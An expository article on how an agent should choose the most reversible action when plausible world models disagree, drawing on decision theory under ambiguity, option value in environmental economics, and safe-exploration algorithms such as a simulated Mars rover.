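# Disagreement among world models about which actions are reversible

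## Why "choose the most reversible action" depends on the world model

A reversibility default is a rule that an agent, such as a doctor, a government or a computer program, should take the action whose effects it can most easily undo when it is unsure what to do. A doctor who cannot tell which of two drugs suits a patient might start with the one that leaves the body within a day, watch what happens, and switch if it goes badly. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until the agent knows more.

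The rule is useful for software agents that send mail, edit databases and book travel on their own. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that such an agent's flexibility is limited because once it does something it cannot undo, some final outcomes are permanently out of reach, and better planning cannot recover them. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error with nobody to reset them, shows how small risks add up. If every step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of entering a state with no way back, the chance of avoiding all such states for $t$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. At a risk of one in a thousand per step, it is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

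All of this is a reason to prefer reversible actions, provided the agent can tell which ones they are. To do that, the agent has to use a model of the world to predict what would happen if it acted and then tried to go back. An agent in doubt about its actions has several models that fit its evidence, and these may rank different actions as the most reversible.

### World models, return plans and reachability

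A world model describes which states the world can be in and how each action changes them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it more narrowly, and more usefully here, as an approximation, with limited error, of the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Zhu also notes that a model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction. Two competent models can therefore differ about what a state contains, as well as about what happens next.

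The plausible set contains the world models that the agent's evidence does not rule out. Its size is partly a design choice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent that judges each policy by its worst expected result over a set of world models. A single number controls how many models the set includes, and a larger set makes the agent more cautious.

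To undo an action, the agent needs a return plan, which is a sequence of actions or a policy (a rule that picks the next action in each state) that brings the world back to where it started. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent that has placed an order and wants to return to having the item in its cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, at a cost of 1 per step. If the order has shipped, sending the item back costs 10, so the whole return costs 12. In either case, the item may sell out before the agent adds it to the cart, and then the agent has to search again. Assuming that an outcome which stays possible eventually occurs, the agent will eventually succeed, but the cost has no upper bound.

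Even a single, fully specified model supports more than one notion of "reversible". Canonaco and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if each of its outcomes has some possible sequence of events that leads back, and strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return under that long-run assumption. They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found at least a weak way back for 900. For 383 of those, they could put a ceiling on the cost of a guaranteed return, and for another 506 they found guaranteed returns without a ceiling.

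Reachability is the graded version of the idea: how surely or how quickly one state can follow from another. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) defines it as the difficulty of getting from one state to the other, and the difficulty may be much greater in one direction. *Learning to Undo* (2025) turns it into a probability that a program can estimate from experience. After each action the program waits a fixed number of steps, $K$. It records a 1 if the world has come back to a state that matches the earlier one and a 0 if it has not, and it keeps a running average. That average depends on what the program happened to do during those steps. A planner would want the figure for the best return plan available, which for a model $m$ is

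$$R_m(a) = \max_{\pi}\; \Pr\nolimits_m\big(\text{the world is back within } K \text{ steps} \mid \text{action } a, \text{ then return plan } \pi\big).$$

To define going "back" to a state, a model has to include a same-state relation, which specifies the differences to ignore when calling two states the same. Without one, no action would be reversible, because the time will always be different. Under the reversibility default, the agent chooses the action with the highest $R_m(a)$. This rule is definite when there is one model, but with several models, the agent has several values of $R_m(a)$ for each action and no rule for combining them.

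### Acting only when every model agrees

One cautious way to handle several models is to act only on what they have in common. The economist Truman Bewley gave this idea a precise form, which Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, restate. A person compares an alternative $f$ with the status quo $g$. The person has no single probability distribution over the ways the world might be, only a set $C$ of them, each a different theory of what is going on. The rule is to leave the status quo only if

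$$E_\mu[u(f)] > E_\mu[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ in } C,$$

that is, only if the alternative has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Since each world model yields a distribution over what follows an action, a plausible set can play the part of $C$.

Suppose the standard treatment for a disease works in half of all patients, and a new treatment would work in between 40 and 70 per cent, depending on which of the theories the doctor takes seriously is correct. Neither treatment beats the other under every theory, so the doctor keeps the standard one. If the new treatment had been the standard, the doctor would have kept that instead.

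In decision theory terms, the preferences are incomplete. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and transitivity. Bewley's preferences are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), but they leave some pairs unranked. If A instead counts as at least as good as B whenever at least one distribution in the set supports that, every pair is ranked but transitivity fails. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) treats the set as a panel of experts who must all agree, and some pairs remain unranked because the experts often disagree.

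An agent that requires agreement therefore needs a default for when agreement is missing. Bewley's default is the status quo, and developers of software agents often choose something close to it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for the model to do research and make recommendations, rather than act, when the user's intent is ambiguous. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) would have an agent act if one action is acceptable under all the preferences the user might have, and ask the user if each possible set of preferences can be satisfied but no single action satisfies them all.

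An agent cannot always maintain the status quo, and asking for guidance takes time. The natural substitute is the reversibility default, under which an agent that has to change the status quo should choose the change that is easiest to undo. But applying this default requires ranking actions by reversibility. If plausible world models rank them differently, the default reintroduces the disagreement it was meant to resolve.

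### Customer records under three models

Suppose a company's database contains duplicate customer records, and some customers are getting two bills. An agent can stop the double billing tonight either by moving all the records to a new store whose billing software handles duplicates, or by merging the duplicates in the existing database. It does not know which the company would prefer, so it looks for the more reversible action.

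Three world models fit what the agent has seen.

In model 1, the new store keeps everything, so the agent can go back by copying the records to the old store. The agent can split merged records again using a log of the merges, though an occasional pair is ambiguous.

In model 2, the new store silently drops fields it does not recognise, so copying the records back restores the originals only if the dropped fields were empty. Model 2 also includes a slightly less reliable merge log.

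Model 3 has the same mechanics as model 1 but includes the database's internal record numbers in the state. Copying the records back usually preserves the numbers. A merge destroys one number from each pair, and the database never reuses a number.

| Chance of getting back | Move to new store | Merge in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (the store keeps everything) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 (the store drops fields) | 0.20 | 0.85 |
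| Model 3 (record numbers count) | 0.95 | 0 |

Moving is the more reversible action under model 1, and merging is under model 2. If we consider only these two models, Bewley's test, applied to the chance of getting back, ranks neither action above the other.

The agent could instead average over the two models. Let $p$ be the probability it gives model 1, and $1-p$ the probability it gives model 2. Moving then has an average chance of return of $0.99p + 0.20(1-p)$, and merging has $0.90p + 0.85(1-p)$. Moving has the higher average only if $0.09p > 0.65(1-p)$, which means $p$ above about 0.88. An agent that is 85 per cent sure the new store works properly should still merge, because moving raises the chance of return by only 0.09 if model 1 is right and lowers it by 0.65 if model 2 is right.

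Judging each action by its worst case also favours merging, at 0.85 against 0.20 for moving. A fixed threshold can give the same result. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) counts an action as reversible if the probability that it leads to a recoverable state meets a chosen minimum. If the agent sets that minimum at 0.8 and requires it in every model, merging counts as reversible but moving doesn't.

If the agent considers model 3 again, the worst case for merging drops to 0, so the worst-case rule switches to moving, even though the worst case for moving is only 0.20. No action meets the 0.8 threshold any more, because moving fails in model 2 and merging fails in model 3. These results change only because the agent is considering one more model, as it has learned nothing new about the store or the merge log.

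### Three kinds of disagreement

The numbers in the table differ for three separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest kind of disagreement, both models contain an effect but differ on whether the agent can undo it. Merging has a return chance of 0.90 in model 1 and 0.85 in model 2 because the two differ on how far the log can be trusted. This gap is small, but it would be large if, say, one model had the log overwritten every night. Either way, the agent knows it can check by merging some copied records, trying to split them, and counting the failures.

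The dropped fields are a case of hidden irreversibility, a permanent effect that some or all plausible models leave out. Model 1 omits the loss entirely rather than giving it a low probability, so no calculation inside the model will reveal it. A test designed with model 1 in mind may miss it too. If the agent moves a thousand records there and back and counts them, it will find a thousand, even though the records have lost fields. *REVERSAL-BENCH* recommends checking true reachability in a simulation rather than trusting statistical shortcuts. That is sound advice for a benchmark, where the simulator is the world. Outside a benchmark, the simulator is another world model, and if it is built on model 1, the simulation will not show the loss either.

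There is a formal reason to expect such gaps even in capable agents. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent good enough at long chains of goals must have learned a world model, which an observer can recover from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on chains of up to 101 sub-goals, the theorem's formula allows an error of about 0.005 in the recovered probability of a one-in-a-thousand transition. That is nearly five times the true value, so a model that gives the transition zero probability is within the bound. Yet an unattended agent with a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand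 steps. The theorem does not cover strictly permanent losses, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

If every model in the plausible set omits the loss, their agreement is no evidence that the action is reversible. An agent that checks only for disagreement among its models will miss the loss.

Model 3 introduces a disagreement about the same-state relation. Models 1 and 3 can match on every byte that the database will contain after a merge and a split, but differ on whether that result counts as a return to the state before the merge. Splitting more test records will not resolve this disagreement, because both models already predict what the test would show. A credence in model 3 is odd for the same reason, since it is not the probability of anything the database might do.

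Canonaco and colleagues define reversal strictly, as a return to the exact prior state, and build on an earlier result about when no single fixed plan can achieve it. If an action overwrites a value without first checking it, different starting states can lead to the same later state, and one plan cannot return to each of them. For example, merging records 17 and 52 leaves record 17, as would merging records 17 and 60, and only a log kept elsewhere can distinguish the two.

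Practical systems differ in which actions they classify as reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created and then deleted a table in SQLite, a common database program, and an empty internal table for numbering records remained. Two ways of labelling reversibility also gave different results for 118 of 481 software tools. Zhai and colleagues separate actions with an exact inverse, such as creating a file, from those the agent can only compensate for, such as booking a ticket and then cancelling it for a fee. Compensation succeeds if it leaves the world in an acceptable state, and what is acceptable depends on what somebody values.

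The proposed answers address different parts of the problem. An agent can weigh the models by credence, in which case its decision about the customer records depends on whether 0.88 is too much confidence to place in the new store. It can adopt a unanimity rule, treating an action as reversible only if it is reversible in every plausible model, and ask a person when no action qualifies. The people who use the records can decide whether the numbers matter. The company can prepare a way to undo the action, for instance by keeping an untouched copy of the old database for a month. Or one can reject the default, arguing that every option forecloses something, including allowing another night of double bills. Real cases for testing these answers include deleted databases and climate models of Arctic sea ice and the Atlantic circulation.

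## Weighing the models by probability

An agent that does not know whether a drug works can assign a probability to the claim and choose the action with the best average result. It could treat reversibility the same way, because whether it can undo an action is also a fact about the world. The agent would assign a probability to each plausible model, work out how each action would turn out under each model, including what undoing it would require, and choose the action with the best probability-weighted average. It would then need no separate rule for disagreement about which actions are reversible.

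Averaging has the advantage that a far-fetched model cannot control the decision, as it can under the worst-case rule. When the agent with the duplicate customer records added a third model, the worst-case choice changed from merging to moving. If the agent averages instead and gives the new model a credence of 1 per cent, adding it can change each action's average chance of return by at most 0.01.

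Averaging also accounts for what is at stake. Being unable to go back is bad because of what the agent may lose, and an average over outcomes already includes that loss. Economists have worked this way since Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, when to develop land that nobody could restore. They concluded that irreversibility lowers an action's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", rather than ruling the action out (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, *Quasi-Option Value*, 1985).

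### What waiting is worth

*Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) presents Arrow and Fisher's analysis as a two-period decision tree. A landowner can develop the land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent and pays $D_1$ in the first period and $D_2$ in the second. Preservation pays only in the second period, and the owner does not know how much. It pays $H$ with probability $p$ and $L$ otherwise, where $H > D_2 > L$.

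If no news will arrive between the periods, preserving the land throughout is worth $pH + (1-p)L$ on average, and the owner should develop at once if $D_1 + D_2$ is larger. If the owner will learn the value of preservation before the second period, then preserving at first is worth more, because the owner can still develop after bad news:

$$pH + (1-p)D_2.$$

The difference between the two expressions is $(1-p)(D_2 - L)$. Economists call it the quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older "option value" that was a kind of risk premium. Here, "option value" means the quasi-option value. In this model, the prospect of new information never makes immediate development more attractive, and for some values of the benefits it leads the owner to preserve rather than develop.

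Claude Henry reached the same conclusion independently in 1974. According to Basili and Fontini's *Quasi-option value under ambiguity* (2005), he also showed that replacing an uncertain problem with a certain one can lead to the wrong choice, even for somebody with no aversion to risk. Fisher and Hanemann find the same mistake in everyday cost-benefit analysis, where analysts tend to use the average of an unknown quantity as if it were the true value. This ignores the decision-maker's ability to respond to new information later.

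The case for waiting depends on new information arriving. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third necessary element, beside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critics that if only development brings the information, the case for doing some development gets stronger. In their example, a company drills exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities. They think this is unusual in environmental decisions, since the doubt is mostly about the value of what development would destroy, and biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anybody clearing the land it grows on.

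### A project that may or may not be permanent

So far the landowner has known that development is permanent. Suppose instead that an agent does not know whether it could undo a project that gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise. It can start now, or pay 2 to wait and find out whether the project would succeed.

If the project is permanent, starting now is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. An agent that waits starts only after good news, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 2 = 5$. If the agent can undo a failed project, losing only 1 instead of 20, starting now is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 1 = 6.7$. Waiting is still worth 5, because an agent that waits never has a failed project to undo.

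| Average value | Start now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The project is permanent | 1 | 5 |
| The agent can undo it for 1 | 6.7 | 5 |

The two models recommend different actions. Let $q$ be the agent's credence that the project is permanent. Waiting is better if

$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 6.7 < 5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{1.7}{5.7} \approx 0.30.$$

An agent that is 65 per cent sure it could go back should therefore wait, and one that is 75 per cent sure should start.

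The option value differs from the advantage of waiting over starting now. If the project is permanent and waiting brought no news, an agent that waited would lose 2 and then start the project anyway, for a total of $-1$. News raises this total to 5, so the option value is 6. That is the chance of failure times the loss, $0.3 \times 20$, which agrees with the formula that Fisher and Hanemann derive for a project worth starting on average. The advantage of waiting over starting now is only $5 - 1 = 4$. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist, A. M. Freeman, had confused the two. The option value is never negative, but the advantage of waiting can be, so a positive option value doesn't settle whether to wait.

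Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes a similar split between two literatures. By "option value", environmental economists usually mean the value of learning given that the land is preserved (6 in the example), while investment theorists following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck mean the net value of preserving the land when learning is possible (4). Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes the environmental economists' option value from the value of information in the whole decision, and shows that the value of information bounds it. In the example, the prospect of news raises the best the agent can do from 1 to 5, and this gain of 4 is a lower bound on the option value of 6.

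Fisher and Hanemann also endorse Freeman's remark that option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. The 5 in the table already includes everything the agent gains by keeping its choice open. If the agent gave waiting a further bonus for being reversible, it would count the same benefit twice. On this view, an agent needs a separate preference for reversible actions only to correct for a failure to think ahead.

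The learning program in *Learning to Undo* uses such a correction. It subtracts $\lambda(1-\Phi)$ from the reward for each action, where $\Phi$ is its running estimate of the chance of getting back and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The deduction depends only on that chance, so it is the same for a harmful dead end and a harmless one. It is meant to counter the tendency of such programs to overrate the future value of their actions. In a toy task of walking along a cliff edge, the full method cut falls by more than 99.8 per cent and raised the average return by 55 per cent. Tests of the separate components showed that the rollback, which puts the program back in its previous state after a bad step, was critical and produced most of the benefit. An agent outside a simulator may not be able to undo its steps this way.

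When a project's size can vary, doubt about permanence also affects how much to do. In Mäler's model, the owner chooses an amount of development now and can adjust it later, but with probability $q$ only increases will be possible. As $q$ rises, the best initial amount falls from the amount that would be right if development were certainly reversible to the amount that would be right if it were certainly permanent. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi 1985) finds that any chance of a binding constraint on later changes affects the initial investment. The direction of the effect depends on the constraint. For example, if the government may be unable to scale up a policy later, it should start with a larger one.

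This is more complicated when development can be reversed at a cost. If restoring each unit of land costs the same amount, Mäler finds that the prospect of more information reduces initial development if it would otherwise be large, but increases it if it would otherwise be small. He suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagreed about whether uncertainty over climate change was a reason to cut emissions faster. The result depends on a sudden jump in cost at the first unit restored, and in Mäler's analysis it disappears if the cost rises smoothly from zero. So even when everyone agrees that an action can be reversed at a cost, whether caution means doing less can depend on how that cost rises with the amount restored.

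### When the credence is a range

The agent may have no good reason to settle on a single value of $q$. Perhaps similar projects have proved permanent anywhere from one time in ten to six times in ten, depending on which ones count as similar. Starting now is worth 6.13 at a credence of 0.1 and 3.28 at 0.6, while waiting is worth 5. Bewley's test ranks neither action above the other, because the range includes values above and below 0.30. At the midpoint, 0.35, waiting is only slightly better than starting now (5 against 4.71), and the agent has no particular reason to trust the midpoint.

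Economists call this situation ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty. The usual way to get a definite answer is to judge each action by its worst case, which here is its lowest average value. *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (Ferrari, Li and Riedel, 2020) proves that an investor who follows this rule has exactly one optimal plan for an irreversible investment, and constructs that plan from the worst-case scenario. In the project example, the worst-case value is 3.28 for going ahead and 5 for waiting, so the agent waits.

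Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, show that ambiguity can be a reason to take an irreversible action sooner. In their example, an investor can make one irreversible payment of 145 for a project now worth 100. The project's value rises or falls by half in each of two periods, and the investor applies a discount factor of 0.2 per period. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the investor should wait for two rises in a row, and the opportunity is worth 0.8. Now suppose the investor thinks the chance of a rise is either one half or one quarter, and judges by the worst case. The opportunity is then worth only 0.25, and the investor should commit after a single rise. Ambiguity makes waiting less attractive here because the payoff from waiting depends on a second rise, which the investor now treats as less likely, while the payoff from investing after one rise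 is certain.

Doubt about what follows the commitment can have the opposite effect. Miao and Wang show that an investor who will still be unsure about a project's profits after paying for it may wait longer to invest. They use this distinction to reconcile two earlier results by Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki, who found that ambiguity delays irreversible investment but makes job seekers accept offers sooner.

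The same reversal is possible in the project in the table above, because worst-case reasoning penalises whichever action the agent understands least, and that can be the reversible one. Doubt about permanence affects only the value of starting now, so the worst-case rule favours waiting. But suppose the agent knows that the project is permanent and doubts whether it will learn anything by waiting. If news arrives with probability $r$, waiting is worth $5r - (1-r) = 6r - 1$. If the agent can only place $r$ between 0.3 and 1, waiting has a worst case of 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gets by starting, so the rule favours taking the permanent action at once.

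The answer also depends on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. Basili and Fontini consider an optimist, who values an asset by its highest average over the set of distributions. They apply this to an offshore oil lease with 50 million barrels, where developing the field would cost \$1,600 million and yield only about \$1,516 million at present. The higher and lower market quotes for oil give option values of \$38.9 million and \$38.5 million, and they take the larger. More ambiguity raises the value of the opportunity for their optimist and lowers it for Miao and Wang's pessimist. The oil example involves very little ambiguity, since the gap between buying and selling prices in a busy market is tiny compared with a credence that runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

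So work on ambiguity can turn a range into a decision, but only by adding an attitude that the evidence does not supply. No such attitude is needed to show that more information would help. Suppose the agent could run a quick, reliable test of whether the project is permanent before choosing. It would then wait if the project is permanent and start if it is not, for an expected value of $5q + 6.7(1-q)$. Compared with the better of the two untested choices, the test gains $4q$ when $q$ is below the threshold and $1.7(1-q)$ when it is above. The gain is at least 0.4 across the whole range from 0.1 to 0.6, so the agent should run the test if doing so loses less value than that, even if it cannot decide between starting and waiting.

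### The chance of getting home

The project involves a single decision, but a robot exploring unfamiliar ground makes thousands, and each can affect whether it gets back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, work out how to average over models in this setting. A Markov decision process is a world model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The guarantees for most exploration methods at the time assumed that any state could be reached from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that this is false for most physical systems, such as a helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

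Their agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over world models. It leaves a home state $s_0$ following an outbound policy $\pi_o$, and at some time $T$ an operator may recall it. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \delta.$$

$B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 if it never does, so the innermost average in the formula is the chance of getting home from $S_T$, the place where the agent is when it is recalled, if the model $P$ is correct. The next average is over the places where the agent might be when it is recalled, and the outermost is over the models, weighted by the agent's belief in each. The user picks the safety level $\delta$. A level of 1 is usually too strict, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of a sequence of events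 that breaks the system.

This resembles the average of $R_m(a)$ over the plausible set, with two differences. First, the return policy has to be the same under every model, since an agent that does not know which of two roads home is open cannot plan on taking the open one. Second, safety is a property of whole policies rather than individual actions. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state, yet one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. A list that labels individual actions as reversible or irreversible would misjudge one of these policies.

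The belief can also link different parts of the world, so that what the agent sees in one place changes its estimate for places it has not visited. Moldovan and Abbeel think such links are usually necessary. Without them, the agent would have to go down a slope to learn whether it is too steep to climb back up.

### Averaging the chances and averaging the models

Moldovan and Abbeel show that an agent can misjudge whether a policy is safe if it merges its models into one by averaging their transition probabilities. They describe two models, each with probability 0.5, under which a policy of repeating one action is unsafe. The same policy is safe in the average of the two models.

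Averaging two models into one can overstate an agent's chance of getting back to where it started. Suppose the only way home is through a door that always opens when pushed in one model and never opens in the other. With equal credence in the two models, the agent's chance of getting home is 0.5, however often it pushes. In the averaged model, each push works with probability 0.5, so the chance that at least one of ten pushes works is over 99.9 per cent, and an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get home eventually. The results differ because the averaged model treats each push as an independent chance, while in fact only one of the original models is true, and it stays true for every push.

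A planner could make the same mistake with the customer records. If the agent is 85 per cent sure that the new store keeps every field, the average chance of reversing the move is $0.85 \times 0.99 + 0.15 \times 0.20$, or about 0.87. A planner that treated this average as the success rate of each independent attempt to copy the records back would calculate a 99.8 per cent chance of success within three attempts. But if the store has dropped the fields, the second and third copies will lack them too.

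The merged model can also underestimate the chance of return. Suppose the way home passes through two doors that are either both open or both locked, with equal probability. The true chance of return is 0.5, but a merged model that allows one try at each door gives 0.25. The correct procedure is to calculate the chance of return in each model and then average the results, as the formula for $\delta$-safety does. Henry's warning about replacing an uncertain problem with a certain one also applies here.

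The correct procedure is hard to carry out. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They show that a fast method would also solve a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment of values makes at least one item in every clause true. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a world in which the way home passes through one stage for each clause, and the agent can get past a place only if the corresponding variable is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With two or three models and a couple of actions, an agent can calculate the answer directly. The calculation becomes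 difficult when the number of models in the belief doubles with each additional unknown.

Their way round this is to go back to the averaged model and subtract a penalty wherever the original models differ. For action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\Big].$$

This penalty is zero if every model gives the same probabilities for the step, and it becomes more negative as they diverge. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the chance of return in the averaged model, with these penalties added up along the way, is never higher than the true average chance. A policy that passes the penalised test is therefore safe, though the test may reject some safe policies. The planner first finds the best return policy under the penalties, and then finds the outbound policy that is expected to gather the most information while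 keeping the penalised chance of return at least $\delta$. Standard methods solve both problems efficiently. After each step the agent updates its belief and plans again.

One of their small test worlds shows how cautious the bound is. An explorer on a grid can drop down any height but can climb only one level at a time. It is considering a move east, and the way back runs through an unseen square that has a one in five chance of being too high to enter, so the true chance of return is 0.8. In the averaged model, the explorer can keep trying to enter the square until it succeeds, so return is certain. The penalty is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ per attempt, and the explorer needs an average of 1.25 attempts in that model, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the guaranteed chance of return is 0.6. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer makes the move at safety levels up to 0.6, and they note that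 the method overestimates the risk of failure by a factor of two.

### The Mars experiment

The larger test used real terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. Signals take so long to reach Mars that a rover could travel about 20 m before new instructions arrived, so it has to plan for itself. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, which made many descents irreversible. It had rough height estimates from orbital images and measured nearby ground more accurately as it moved. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps at several safety levels and measured how much uncertainty (entropy) it removed from its map.

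| Planner | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| Safe at 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| Safe at 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| Safe at 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater. At a safety level of 0.98 the rover learned more than twice as much, and at 0.70 about eleven times as much. No policy met a level of 1. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried the shortcut of requiring a 0.98 chance of return in the averaged model, without any penalty. That rover did as badly as the unconstrained one, so the mistake about averaging removed nearly all the benefit of the safety constraint.

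These runs were simulated over one piece of ground, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other terrain. Still, they show that a preference for being able to return need not slow exploration, because a rover that gets stuck stops learning. Being too strict does reduce learning, as the rover learned nearly five times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98. The guarantee is also relative to the rover's beliefs, so it gives no protection against an irreversible hazard that none of its models includes, such as soft sand.

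To set the safety level properly, an agent also needs to know how much it could lose, as well as how likely it is to be able to go back. In the project with the 0.30 threshold, starting now is worthwhile only if the chance of being able to go back is at least about 0.70. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 20, and undoing the project still cost 1, the required chance would rise to about 0.97. An agent that applies one value of $\delta$ to every decision will therefore be too cautious about small losses or too willing to risk large ones.

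## Requiring a way back in every plausible model

An agent that weighs its models by probability will sometimes take an action that is permanent in one of them. At a safety level of 0.7, for example, a rover may take a route with a 30 per cent chance of leaving it stranded. Under the unanimity rule, the agent treats an action as reversible only if it is reversible in every model in the plausible set, however little credence it gives to some of them. With $R_m(a)$ as the best available chance of getting back after action $a$ in model $m$, and $\delta$ as the chance the agent requires, a first version of the rule accepts $a$ if

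$$R_m(a) \ge \delta \quad \text{for every model } m \text{ in the plausible set.}$$

The case for the rule is that the agent can correct only one of the two mistakes it might make. If it wrongly treats a reversible action as permanent, it holds back, keeps learning, and can act later if the opportunity lasts. If it takes a permanent action that it thought was reversible, it can't undo the action after discovering the mistake. Averaging over the models can account for this by including the size of the loss, but it also requires a probability that the action is permanent. The agent's estimate of that probability is often poor because it has no record of returning from states it has never visited.

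The unanimity rule is a filter, so it can reject every action. This happened with the customer records when the agent required a 0.8 chance of return and considered all three models. The worst-case rule always selects an action, since some action always has the least bad worst case.

### Checking every possible outcome

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash et al., 2019) turns this kind of caution into an algorithm for a robot on unfamiliar ground. In the robot's deterministic world, the same action in the same state always has the same result, but the robot does not know the result in advance. It starts in one of a small set of home states and knows how to get from any of them to any other. For a drone, these might be different ways of hovering. A state is safe if the robot can get from there to a home state. The same-state relation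 is therefore loose, because reaching any home state counts as being back.

Without a further assumption, the robot could never try anything new, because a new action might lead anywhere. Bıyık and colleagues assume continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. For constants $L_s$ and $L_a$, the same action taken in two states a distance $d$ apart leads to states at most $L_s d$ apart, and two actions that differ by $d$, taken in the same state, lead to states at most $L_a d$ apart.

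Each past observation then limits what an untried action can do. Suppose the robot once took action $a'$ in state $s'$ and ended up in $s''$. If it now takes action $a$ in state $s$, it must end up within a distance $L_s d(s,s') + L_a d(a,a')$ of $s''$. The set of possible outcomes, $f_u(s,a)$, contains the states that satisfy this limit for every observation in the record $T$:

$$f_u(s,a) = \bigcap_{(s',a',s'') \in T} \big\{x : d(x,s'') \le L_s\, d(s,s') + L_a\, d(a,a')\big\}.$$

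Any model that fits the observations and the continuity assumption predicts an outcome in this set. An action is safe if the whole set lies inside the safe set $S$, so the robot can check safety without probabilities.

The algorithm uses the same test to enlarge the safe set $S$. It adds a state $s$ if $s$ has an action whose possible outcomes are all in $S$. Other states may then pass the test, so the algorithm repeats this step until $S$ stops growing.

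Bıyık and colleagues' first simulation, Muddy Jumper, has a robot jumping along a line. The ground is firm between positions $-3$ and 3, where a jump of 2 moves the robot by exactly 2. Further out, mud shortens every jump, and from 9 onwards the robot cannot move at all. Here $L_s$ is 3 and $L_a$ is 1. If the robot has jumped back by 3 from position 3 and landed at 0, the same jump from position 4 must land within 3 of 0, because the start has shifted by one unit and $L_s$ is 3. That landing is on firm ground, so position 4 is safe even though the robot has never been there. If the robot has also made the mirror-image jump, $-4$ is safe too. A landing anywhere between $-4$ and 4 is now acceptable, which makes position 4.33 safe. Repeating the calculation converges to 4.5, so the robot can extend the safe region by half without leaving the firm ground.

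The robot can now jump from 0 by up to 4.5. A jump of 3 is known to land at 3, so a jump of 4.5 must land between 1.5 and 4.5, all of which is safe. The algorithm forbids a jump of 5 because it might land at 5, which the robot has not yet shown to be safe, even though the robot could easily get back from there.

New observations can only shrink the sets of possible outcomes, so a state that has passed the test never fails it later. To choose what to try next, the algorithm estimates how many possible outcomes, across all states and actions, each untried action would rule out. It divides this by the number of steps needed to reach and try the action, and picks the action with the highest result. The robot gets there using moves it already knows, then takes one uncertain action.

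In Muddy Jumper, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions. The cautious methods avoided getting stuck, and Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm enlarged the safe set more efficiently than the others.

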